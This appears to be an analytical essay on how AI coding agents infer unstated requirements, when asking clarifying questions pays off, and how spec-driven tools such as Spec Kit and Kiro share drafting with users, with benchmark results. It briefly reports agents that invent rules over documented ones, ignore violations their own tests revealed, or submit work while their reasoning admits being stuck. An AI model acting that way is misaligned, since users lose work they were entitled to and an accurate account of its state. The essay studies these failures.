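Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval to measure how well agents infer missing requirements. It separates the stated requirements, which appear in the user's instruction, from the true requirements, which the task actually imposes. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones. In the shop's case, the owner states that the module should retry payments, but the true requirements also include charging each order only once. Whether the agent infers this requirement depends on what it has read and understood.

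Each true requirement rᵢ is a yes-or-no check on the finished project, x, and the work succeeds only if every check passes:

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

An agent can discover a missing requirement from the project before it delivers anything, or it can deliver faulty work and wait for the user to run into the problem and give a better instruction. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for the ability to satisfy all the true requirements while the user's instructions are still incomplete.

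The benchmark has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments and studies of devices. Every task has five true requirements, and the agent can find each one in the code, in the records or by running an experiment. The short version of the instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Some instructions also contain a mistaken suggestion. In one, the user proposes splitting SQL text (code that queries a database) at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas.

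A team of AI agents drafted the tasks by rewriting ones that already had complete specifications. Human experts then ran agents on every task, read the results and fixed any faults. They checked that the evidence for each requirement pointed to a single correct behaviour, and that no file the agent could see stated a requirement outright.

Liu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions. In the Literal condition, the agent received a short instruction and was told to treat it as the complete specification. In the Partial condition, it received the same instruction but was told to treat it as evidence, inspect the project, run experiments and ask questions if necessary. In the Full condition, it was told to do the same as in Partial, but the instruction spelled out every requirement. Under Literal and Partial, the agent could submit up to four times. After a failed submission, another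 model, playing the user, was told of one consequence, such as an order that was charged twice, and wrote a new instruction.

| Tasks completed (%) | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
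| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

These are the eight models that Liu and colleagues class as frontier models. All eight could do most of the tasks when the instruction was complete, but their scores on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when it was incomplete. Four smaller models did badly in every condition, so little can be learned about inference from their results. The experiment included no Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5.6 series, so current systems may do better.

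Success is also a strict measure, because a task fails if the agent misses even one requirement out of five. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 94.1% of requirements under Full and 69.4% under Partial, a fall of about 25 points, while its success rate fell by 53 points. An agent that meets most of the requirements still needs close supervision.

Treating the instruction as evidence still worked clearly better than executing it literally. On the first submission, the share of requirements met was 16 to 34 percentage points higher in the Partial condition than in the Literal condition, and it was still 7 to 24 points higher after four submissions. The gain in completed tasks on the first submission was smaller, about 2 to 19 points. Measured by the share of requirements met, inference closed between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap between Literal and Full.

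The comparison probably overstates how much an ordinary user would gain by telling an agent to treat instructions as evidence. Liu and colleagues designed the Literal condition as a control and told the agent to infer nothing. They did not test an agent with its usual prompt, and such an agent would presumably make some inferences anyway.

The models inferred missing requirements better in software than in research. On the first submission, models in the Partial condition met 56% to 81% as many software requirements as they did with full instructions, but only 30% to 66% as many research requirements. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of evidence available. When code violates an unstated requirement, something the agent can run will usually go wrong. A research requirement might concern the range of values to test or the controls to include. An experiment that ignores such a requirement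 will still run without an error, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading the records.

### Why agents missed the evidence

Complaints from the simulated user helped, but many requirements stayed unmet. In the attempt after the first submission, the models met between 37% and 59% of the requirements behind a complaint. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before a complaint pointed to them. Two submissions after a complaint, 40% of the requirements behind it were still unmet, although the same models met 84% of these when the instruction stated them.

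The likely reason is that a complaint describes a consequence rather than the rule a specification would give. If an owner reports that an order was charged twice, an agent can refund that order, or block a second charge for it, without stopping the retry module from charging the next customer twice.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts from the Partial condition and assigned each a main cause.

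| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25% |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but the agent never corrected it | 21% |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% |
| The agent followed a mistaken belief of the user's, despite records that contradicted it | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
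| A repair broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for instance by repeating the same call | 24% |

The first five causes all involve mishandling evidence, and together they account for 72 of the 100 failures. The smaller models had 14 of the 24 breakdowns. Among the frontier models, mishandling evidence caused at least 68 of 82 failures.

The agents had more trouble weighing evidence than finding it. In a fifth of the failures, the decisive fact had appeared in the output of the agent's own test, and only 5% came from never running the right test. The agents followed a mistaken user too faithfully in 10% of cases, but in 25% they invented a rule where the project already had one and defended it through later submissions. Telling an agent to take instructions less literally could reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

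Making the agent plan before it acts did not raise the success rate of any of the three models Liu and colleagues tested. Each model drew up a plan in one phase and carried it out in the next. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8% to 55.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 66.3% to 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but that is probably noise, since Luna averaged 44.7% without a plan when the experiment was repeated three times.

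The agents often stopped exploring too soon, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then followed that plan. The separate planning phase seems to have made them settle on the requirements when they knew least about the task. No user reviewed the plans, so the result does not show whether plan approval would have caught the omissions.

### First instructions in real sessions

In TiGanEval the evidence always exists, but in real projects it may not. To find out how often it does, Liu and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers all chose to install a tool that records their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most developers. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

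Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions, in which users wrote an average of 17 messages, and had annotators compare each first instruction with everything the task turned out to need. The annotators judged 56% of the first instructions incomplete, though with a sample of this size the true figure could plausibly be between about 46% and 66%. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

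Liu and colleagues' abstract says the agent could have inferred 52% of the later requirements "from the project", but the annotators counted evidence from anything earlier in the session, including results and error messages from the agent's own work. An agent could therefore have anticipated about half of these requirements before the user raised them, but not necessarily at the start of the session. The annotators also knew how each session ended, which tends to make a requirement look more predictable than it was.

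The wording of a first instruction seldom shows that anything is missing. *RealSWE* (2026) analyses 718 first requests from SWE-chat and finds that most are casual, imperative and confident in tone. The shop owner's request is also imperative and confident, so an agent that waited for signs of hesitation would not have noticed that anything was missing.

Other findings from SWE-chat suggest that users supply much of what they left out after the agent has acted. Baumann and colleagues report that users correct the agent, report a failure or interrupt it in half of all turns, and that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. About 59% of the code agents produce ends up in the user's saved work. Not all of these problems come from missing requirements, because an agent can also fail at a task it has understood.

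The most common type of user in the data is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Baumann and colleagues distinguish these users from "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent. A nitpicker's correction shows a preference the user had all along, and is evidence about both the current task and the next one. A vague requester, however, may have had no preference for the agent to infer.

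### Preferences that leave no trace

The evidence in TiGanEval is unusually good because human experts made sure that it was sufficient and pointed to one answer. In an ordinary project, a test may preserve an old bug, and the documentation may describe a design the team has abandoned. An agent that infers requirements from such material will reproduce the mistakes in it. But the benchmark is harder than real work in one respect, because a real project may well contain a file that states the rule plainly.

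The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. They react to one problem at a time and describe it clearly. When Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 simulated user messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly the right information. Real users may express only part of what they think, or bring up requirements gradually even when nothing has broken. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover this.

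A more basic limit is that the AI agent that designed TiGanEval's tasks was told to choose only requirements that would be necessary "for any reasonable owner of the project". One example is charging each order only once. An agent can infer this by combining a fact from the logs with a preference that all shop owners share, without knowing anything about this particular owner. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can discover what a task needs, not what an individual user likes.

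Personal preferences are much harder to infer. If a user wants [1,3,4] and nothing in the project reflects that, every file the agent reads is equally likely under both readings, and the probability stays at 0.2. A more capable model would do no better, and it might be even more confident in the wrong reading because it knows the usual convention better. Osmani's unexplained 300-millisecond delay poses the same problem.

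An agent that can see more of the user's history is more likely to find evidence of what the user left out. OpenAI's new guidance on memories and past conversations appears to support using that history, since a user who has once explained that "remove duplicates" means deleting every repeated number should not have to explain it again. But a preference from one project may not apply to the next, and Mowshowitz notes that under the guidance, the model should also not overgeneralize from such context or let it override the details of a request.

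The user's history can't help with a preference that the user has never expressed or acted on, or has not yet formed. Some users also change their goals partway through a session. Baumann and colleagues observed this in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. In these cases, the agent has to ask, or guess and let the user react to the result.

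## When should the agent ask instead of assuming?

An agent should ask when the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. Suppose the agent's best reading of a request is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong reading costs L. A question costs c, and the user can answer it with probability r. An agent that acts on its best reading has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. An agent that asks pays c for certain and must still guess if the user has no answer, so its expected loss is c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L. Asking gives the lower loss when:

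r(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a user asks the agent to remove duplicates from a list, and the usual reading of that request is right with probability p = 0.8. A question takes two minutes of the user's time and the user can certainly answer it, so c = 2 and r = 1. If a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes, asking saves an expected 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, well over the 2 minutes it takes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste only 5 minutes, asking saves an expected 1 minute, so the agent should go ahead with its best reading. The two options break even when a wrong guess would waste 10 minutes.

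Halving r doubles the break-even point to 20 minutes. Asking about the 60-minute mistake is still worthwhile because it saves 6 minutes and takes 2, but asking about the 5-minute mistake now saves only half a minute. The shop owner did not know how the payment system behaved, so r was close to zero and the agent had to look in the logs instead of asking.

New evidence can make asking more worthwhile. When the agent found a test that favoured the less usual reading of "duplicates", its best guess changed and p fell to about 0.56. At that p, asking about even the 5-minute mistake saves about 2.2 minutes, just enough to make up for the time spent asking. L matters as much as p, so if a wrong guess could delete something nobody can restore, even a small doubt is reason enough to ask.

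### What the rule leaves out

The agent has to estimate p, and its estimate may be badly wrong. If it puts p at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.5, it expects a question to save only 1.2 minutes in the case of the 60-minute mistake. It therefore guesses, although asking would have saved 30 minutes on average. Richter and Papadakis found that models sometimes repeat the same misreading in every sample, so sampling several answers doesn't reliably reveal this error.

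An agent can also be unsure for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, distinguishes uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. If an agent doesn't understand how a database works, asking the user about their goal will not help.

The two minutes in the example cover only reading and answering the question. The user may also need time to get back to other work, and the agent may sit idle until the reply comes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models separate penalties for notifying the person, for the answer, and for every period in which a task remains unfinished.

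An agent can search existing records before asking the user. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer, so at some point asking becomes the better use of time.

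An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the user to reply. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the user replies.

When one person supervises several agents, a question that one agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The simulation assumes that the system knows all the probabilities and that every answer is correct, so a real team might save less.

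The rule also applies to each question separately. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value of its own may be worth asking because its answer makes a more useful question possible. For example, an agent might need to know who will read a report before it can ask which figures that reader needs.

### How agents find questions worth asking

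The simplest method is to let the model decide when to ask. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model score its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A score of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and the model must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. This method needs no training, but it relies on the model to detect its own assumptions. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one part of the system looks for missing information and another writes the code.

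An older method, *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), has a model write several programs from the same request and runs them on the same inputs to see whether they disagree. If the programs handle duplicates differently, for example, it asks the user about the difference. But programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, and then the user has nothing to clarify.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts by generating many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, which reduces the effect of a single bug. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least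 one input.

For the list of integers, this filter would keep "Should a number that occurs twice stay in the list?" but remove "Should the program use a loop?", because the outputs would be the same with or without a loop. After each reply, the method chooses another question that passed the filter or stops.

Fang and colleagues compared four methods on 419 short programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. The table gives averages over four models. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that matched one on the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and recall is the share of listed questions that the agent asked.

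| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, from a prompt | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Separate check for missing information | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Disagreement between programs (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Questions that change behaviour (CONTRA) | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than three-fifths of the necessary questions. Its behaviour test removed some good questions along with the bad. Without the test, GPT-5-mini's precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but its recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%. CONTRA also can't select questions whose answers don't affect the program's output, such as which files the agent may edit.

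A change in behaviour is only a sign that an answer might matter. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the answer does matter. In one example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

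During training, CLEAT runs the agent from the same point in a conversation several times after asking a question and several times without asking it, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. The difference in average task score is the value of the question. A small controller model learns to predict this value and, once trained, asks only when the prediction is positive. In effect, the controller estimates r(1 − p)L − c as a single number, although c is included only if the benchmark penalizes questions.

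The value of asking a question depends on the agent as well as the question, because an agent that ignores or misuses the answer gains nothing from it. Huang and colleagues remeasure this value as training changes the agent. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings and beat the best alternative by 13.2 points on travel planning. The tests covered personal decisions, tool use and incomplete requests, so the gain may not carry over to coding.

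### Missed questions and useless ones

Several benchmarks from 2026 test what agents gain when they can ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client, who has the full requirements, as many questions as it likes. It must then build the software without further help.

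Two separate runs start where that conversation ends. In one, the agent writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, which makes it possible to tell a misunderstanding from a coding failure.

| Tasks passed (%) | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
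| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

When GPT-5.6 Luna could ask questions, it closed 62% of the gap between its score without questions and its score with full requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash closed 52%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions. A typical user would probably see smaller gains, because the tests require particular inputs, outputs and commands, and the agent had instructions to ask about them. An agent that could not ask might have written useful software that failed the tests.

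An answer also helps only if the agent understands it. Across the nine models, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, agents described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed its tests.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) examine agents' questions more closely in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 150 coding and 150 database tasks and withheld three to five necessary facts from each, such as a value, the meaning of an ambiguous term or how to resolve contradictory requirements. A simulated person supplies a fact if a question targets it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

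| Model | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Hidden facts obtained (recall) | Questions that were relevant (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | |
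| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 mostly failed to ask. Over half of its questions were relevant, but it obtained less than a quarter of the hidden facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained far more of them, but almost two-thirds of its questions were useless. Requiring both models to ask more often might help GPT-5.4 but would probably make Gemini more tiresome to work with.

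An agent can also notice a gap without acting on it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway.

The pass rates understate how well the agents would do in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues chose facts that an agent could neither find nor guess, and an agent fails a task if it lacks even one of them. Newer models have also replaced all four. But the low recall is a problem whatever the pass mark, since the agents could have asked a person who knew every answer.

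Agents seem able to learn the skill of asking. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of hidden facts the model found. Both precision and recall improved, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks.

Changing the harness can help without any training. Edwards and Schuster separated the search for missing information from the coding, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 61.2% to 69.4% on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the task descriptions. Their system also asked less on simple tasks than on complex ones. The same approach barely improved recall in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, so its benefit may depend on the type of task.

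### Questions users can't answer

The simulated people in SWE-Clar and HiL-Bench have all the information the agent needs, so r is close to 1 for any well-aimed question. Real users often know less. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied this using bug reports with information removed. It counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, which is a rough guide to what its writer knew.

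Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace or giving a Python version. Unanswerable ones often concerned the program's internals, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" An agent might need that information, but a user who has only seen the program crash is unlikely to have it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. The training rewarded questions that the report did not already answer, that were specific to the problem, that the user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information most closely associated with success.

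| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks out of 250, so the more important result is that CLARITI needed about two fewer questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, GPT-5 Nano asked only about things already in the report, and CLARITI asked nothing.

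Without the answerability reward, CLARITI did barely better than an agent that asked no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the agent's context. Their figures leave some doubt, because removing the reward lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 Nano did clearly better with about the same share. The reward seems to have improved the questions in some other way too. Even with the reward, over 60% of CLARITI's questions had no answer in the full report or asked for something already stated.

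### When to ask

The rule treats L as fixed, but a mistake usually becomes more expensive as the agent builds on it. By the time the agent asks, some of that cost may be beyond saving. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent doesn't know the goal, that may include almost everything it has done, but if it doesn't know which data source to use, that includes only the steps that use the data.

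To test this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points, whether or not the agent would have asked. They did more than 6,000 runs across 84 task versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks on two of the benchmarks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% of the work | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
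|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use: input data | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: input data | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In tool use, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. The results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In code repair, late answers to these three kinds of question still helped considerably, possibly because an agent can rewrite code. But the samples are small, and some repairs were so short that all five points fell on the first action.

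Some gaps become visible only once work has begun, so asking every question at the outset would not be enough. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about database tasks but not look at the databases, the share of hidden facts it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. An agent should therefore confirm the goal before it starts, explore before it builds much, and ask about other gaps as soon as it finds them.

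When models chose for themselves when to ask, they asked later than this. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Every task had something missing, so 52% isn't obviously too high, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions successfully, 3% against 11%.

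### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports on real use of Claude Code across 500,000 sessions. As tasks became more complex, Claude Code asked questions more often and users interrupted it more often, but questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic gives the rates as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

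Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of these stops. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. It also stopped to request credentials or access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%). When people interrupted, they most often did so to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Perhaps the agent should have asked for some of that information.

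Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before editing anything, may also affect the figures.

The study counts questions but doesn't record whether the user could answer them or whether the answers changed the work. It also can't count the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but complex tasks also leave more details unspecified. If they leave four times as many unspecified, an agent that asks twice as often asks about a smaller share of them.

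## What happens when the agent drafts and the user approves?

An agent can draft its best guess at the whole specification and let the user correct it, instead of asking about each gap. Spec Kit and Kiro, two of the best-known tools for spec-driven development, work this way. The user does far less writing, and someone who could not have listed their preferences in advance may notice when the draft gets one wrong. But the user has to read the draft closely, and can easily overlook a missing requirement because nothing in the draft points to it.

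### How Spec Kit, Kiro and Anthropic's course divide the work

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that works with many coding agents. The user gives a high-level prompt, and the agent generates the full specification. The toolkit's current version keeps this arrangement and adds checks. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* lists nine commands, which the user runs in order.

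| Command | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| `constitution` | States the project's principles | Records them as the standard for every later step |
| `specify` | Describes what to build and why | Writes the specification |
| `clarify` | Answers questions | Asks about gaps and adds the answers to the specification |
| `plan` | Chooses the technology and architecture | Writes the design documents |
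| `checklist` | Ticks each item once satisfied with it | Writes a checklist for the quality of the requirements |
| `tasks` | Starts the step | Breaks the design into an ordered task list |
| `analyze` | Has any problems fixed at their source | Reports conflicts and gaps without editing anything |
| `implement` | Decides whether to proceed if items are unticked | Writes the code |
| `converge` | Repeats the last two steps as needed | Compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for missing work |

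The agent is supposed to follow all of these documents, but only the checklists can pause its work. If an item is unticked, `implement` prompts the user, who can choose to proceed anyway. The reviewer is responsible for ticking the custom checklist, but the agent maintains a built-in checklist when it runs `specify` and `clarify`, so it assesses its own specification. No command asks the user to approve the specification as a whole, so a user who runs `plan` has in effect accepted it, whether or not they have read it.

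For smaller features, GitHub suggests a shorter path that skips `constitution`, `clarify`, `checklist` and `analyze`. The guide's running example is Taskify, a task board whose users can comment on each other's work. The opening description doesn't establish who may edit or delete a comment. On the full path, the agent can ask the user about this during `clarify`. On the shorter path, the agent has to decide in the draft, and the user has to notice what it decided.

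Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, needs the user's explicit approval of each document before it writes the next. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, the user describes a feature and Kiro writes requirements.md, which contains user stories, edge cases and acceptance criteria in the form "WHEN … THE SYSTEM SHALL …". The user reviews the file, adds anything missing and confirms it. Kiro then writes design.md, which covers the architecture and testing strategy. After the user approves the design, Kiro writes the task list. If the user later edits the requirements, Kiro can update the design and tasks to match, so the requirements remain the governing document.

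Kiro's sample requirements show how a draft can settle something the user never considered. Under one requirement, the system must display "Email already registered" when someone signs up with an address already in use. This is common and convenient, but it also lets a stranger find out whether a particular person has an account. A sample prompt on the same page includes secure login and protection against brute-force attacks, but not whether sign-up should reveal existing accounts. A user could easily confirm the requirement without realizing it involves a choice.

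Users can also skip the approvals. In Kiro's *Quick Spec* mode, the agent asks its questions at the start, writes all three documents in one pass and takes the user straight to the task list. Kiro recommends this for prototypes and familiar features, and advises keeping the approval steps for high-stakes or compliance-sensitive work. In this mode, the user may not have thought about any of the specification beyond their own prompt and answers.

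A course from Anthropic extends the arrangement to people who aren't engineers. Someone with an idea describes the problem to Claude in their own words. Claude asks the questions an analyst would ask, about scope, users and constraints, then writes a short file called intent.md. The person corrects anything Claude misunderstood, and the file goes into a shared repository. A product owner must then accept the file before it moves on to design.

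The course's sample file is a proposal to let insurance customers check their claims online. It lists "J. Ortiz (claims operations)" as the author and doesn't mention Claude. That is fair if Ortiz supplied the problem and checked the text, but a reader can't tell which parts came from Ortiz. For example, either Ortiz or Claude could have thought of the constraint against putting new personal data in the customer's session. The product owner's review can't resolve this, because an owner who wasn't part of the conversation can judge whether the idea is worth building but not whether the file matches what Ortiz meant.

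### Specifications used once, kept or treated as the source

How long the user's approval must remain valid depends on how the specification is used afterwards. Böckeler (2025) distinguishes three practices in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. In spec-first development, the specification guides one task, and the team can then discard it. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps it and edits it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and leave the code to the agent.

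Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, judged Kiro to be mostly spec-first. GitHub described Spec Kit's specifications as living documents, but Böckeler thought Spec Kit was also spec-first because it created a new branch (a separate line of changes) for each specification. Spec Kit now makes branches optional but still keeps a separate directory for each feature.

A team that keeps its specifications has to maintain them. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes repositories that, after six months of spec-driven work, contain a second system of requirements, designs and task lists beside the code. These documents are often weeks out of date. Even if a user approved them all, the approval applied to an earlier version of the program.

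Treating the specification as the source avoids this problem, because the agent produces the code from the current text. GitHub's *Spec-driven development* describes a developer who wrote an app entirely in Markdown and had GitHub Copilot turn the Markdown into Go code. Böckeler tried the approach with a test version of the tool Tessl and got different code each time from the same specification. The results became more repeatable only as the specification became more detailed. The approach reminded Böckeler of model-driven development, an older method in which generators built code from formal models. That method never caught on for business software because it was too rigid and took too much work. Böckeler worried that the new approach might combine the same rigidity with the unpredictability of language models.

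In October 2025, Böckeler complained mainly that the tools used one process for jobs of every size. Asked to fix a small bug, Kiro produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit created so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Böckeler never finished that feature, and thought ordinary AI-assisted coding could have produced it in the time spent running Spec Kit and reviewing the results.

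Both makers now offer lighter processes. According to Kiro's *Specs*, bug fixes have their own format, which records the current, expected and unchanged behaviour. Kiro's Quick Spec removes the approval steps, and GitHub's Spec Kit has its shorter path. GitHub also lets teams replace Spec Kit's process.

These changes shorten the process more than they shorten the documents. Quick Spec still produces all three files, so it saves time mainly by letting the user skip the reading. In April, the software consultancy INNOQ (2026) was still describing a simple story, "Create User Profile", that had grown to 1,070 lines of Markdown, including 19 acceptance criteria, database fields, file lists and test checklists. INNOQ objects that such a document settles details nobody needed to decide yet. It also makes the few decisions the user cares about hard to find among the rest.

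Böckeler also warned of a "false sense of control", because the agents often didn't follow the documents. In one trial, Spec Kit's research step described classes (units of code) that already existed. The agent mistook these descriptions for new requirements and generated the classes again. Spec Kit's `converge` command now checks the finished code against the documents, but it looks for missing work, so it might not catch duplicates like these.

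Kiro's requirements analysis is probably the most useful change for a user who has to approve a draft, because it gives them specific decisions to make instead of a long page to read. Sharma explains in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* that it samples several interpretations of each requirement and asks the user to choose when they differ. For example, "Remove the record" could mean erasing the record or only marking it as deleted. The analysis also uses automated reasoning to find requirements that contradict each other. But it can miss a misreading that the model makes every time, and Richter and Papadakis found such misreadings to be common. It also can't detect when a requirement is clear but isn't what the user wants.

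Drafting a specification may also help the agent, even if nobody corrects the draft. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports a test in which a weak model built a banking service with 20 rules. The pass rate was 23.8% both when the model wrote the code directly and when one prompt asked for a specification and then the code. It rose to 45% when the model wrote the specification and then implemented it in a separate step. The sample was tiny, the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18), and the separate step gave the model a second pass at the problem.

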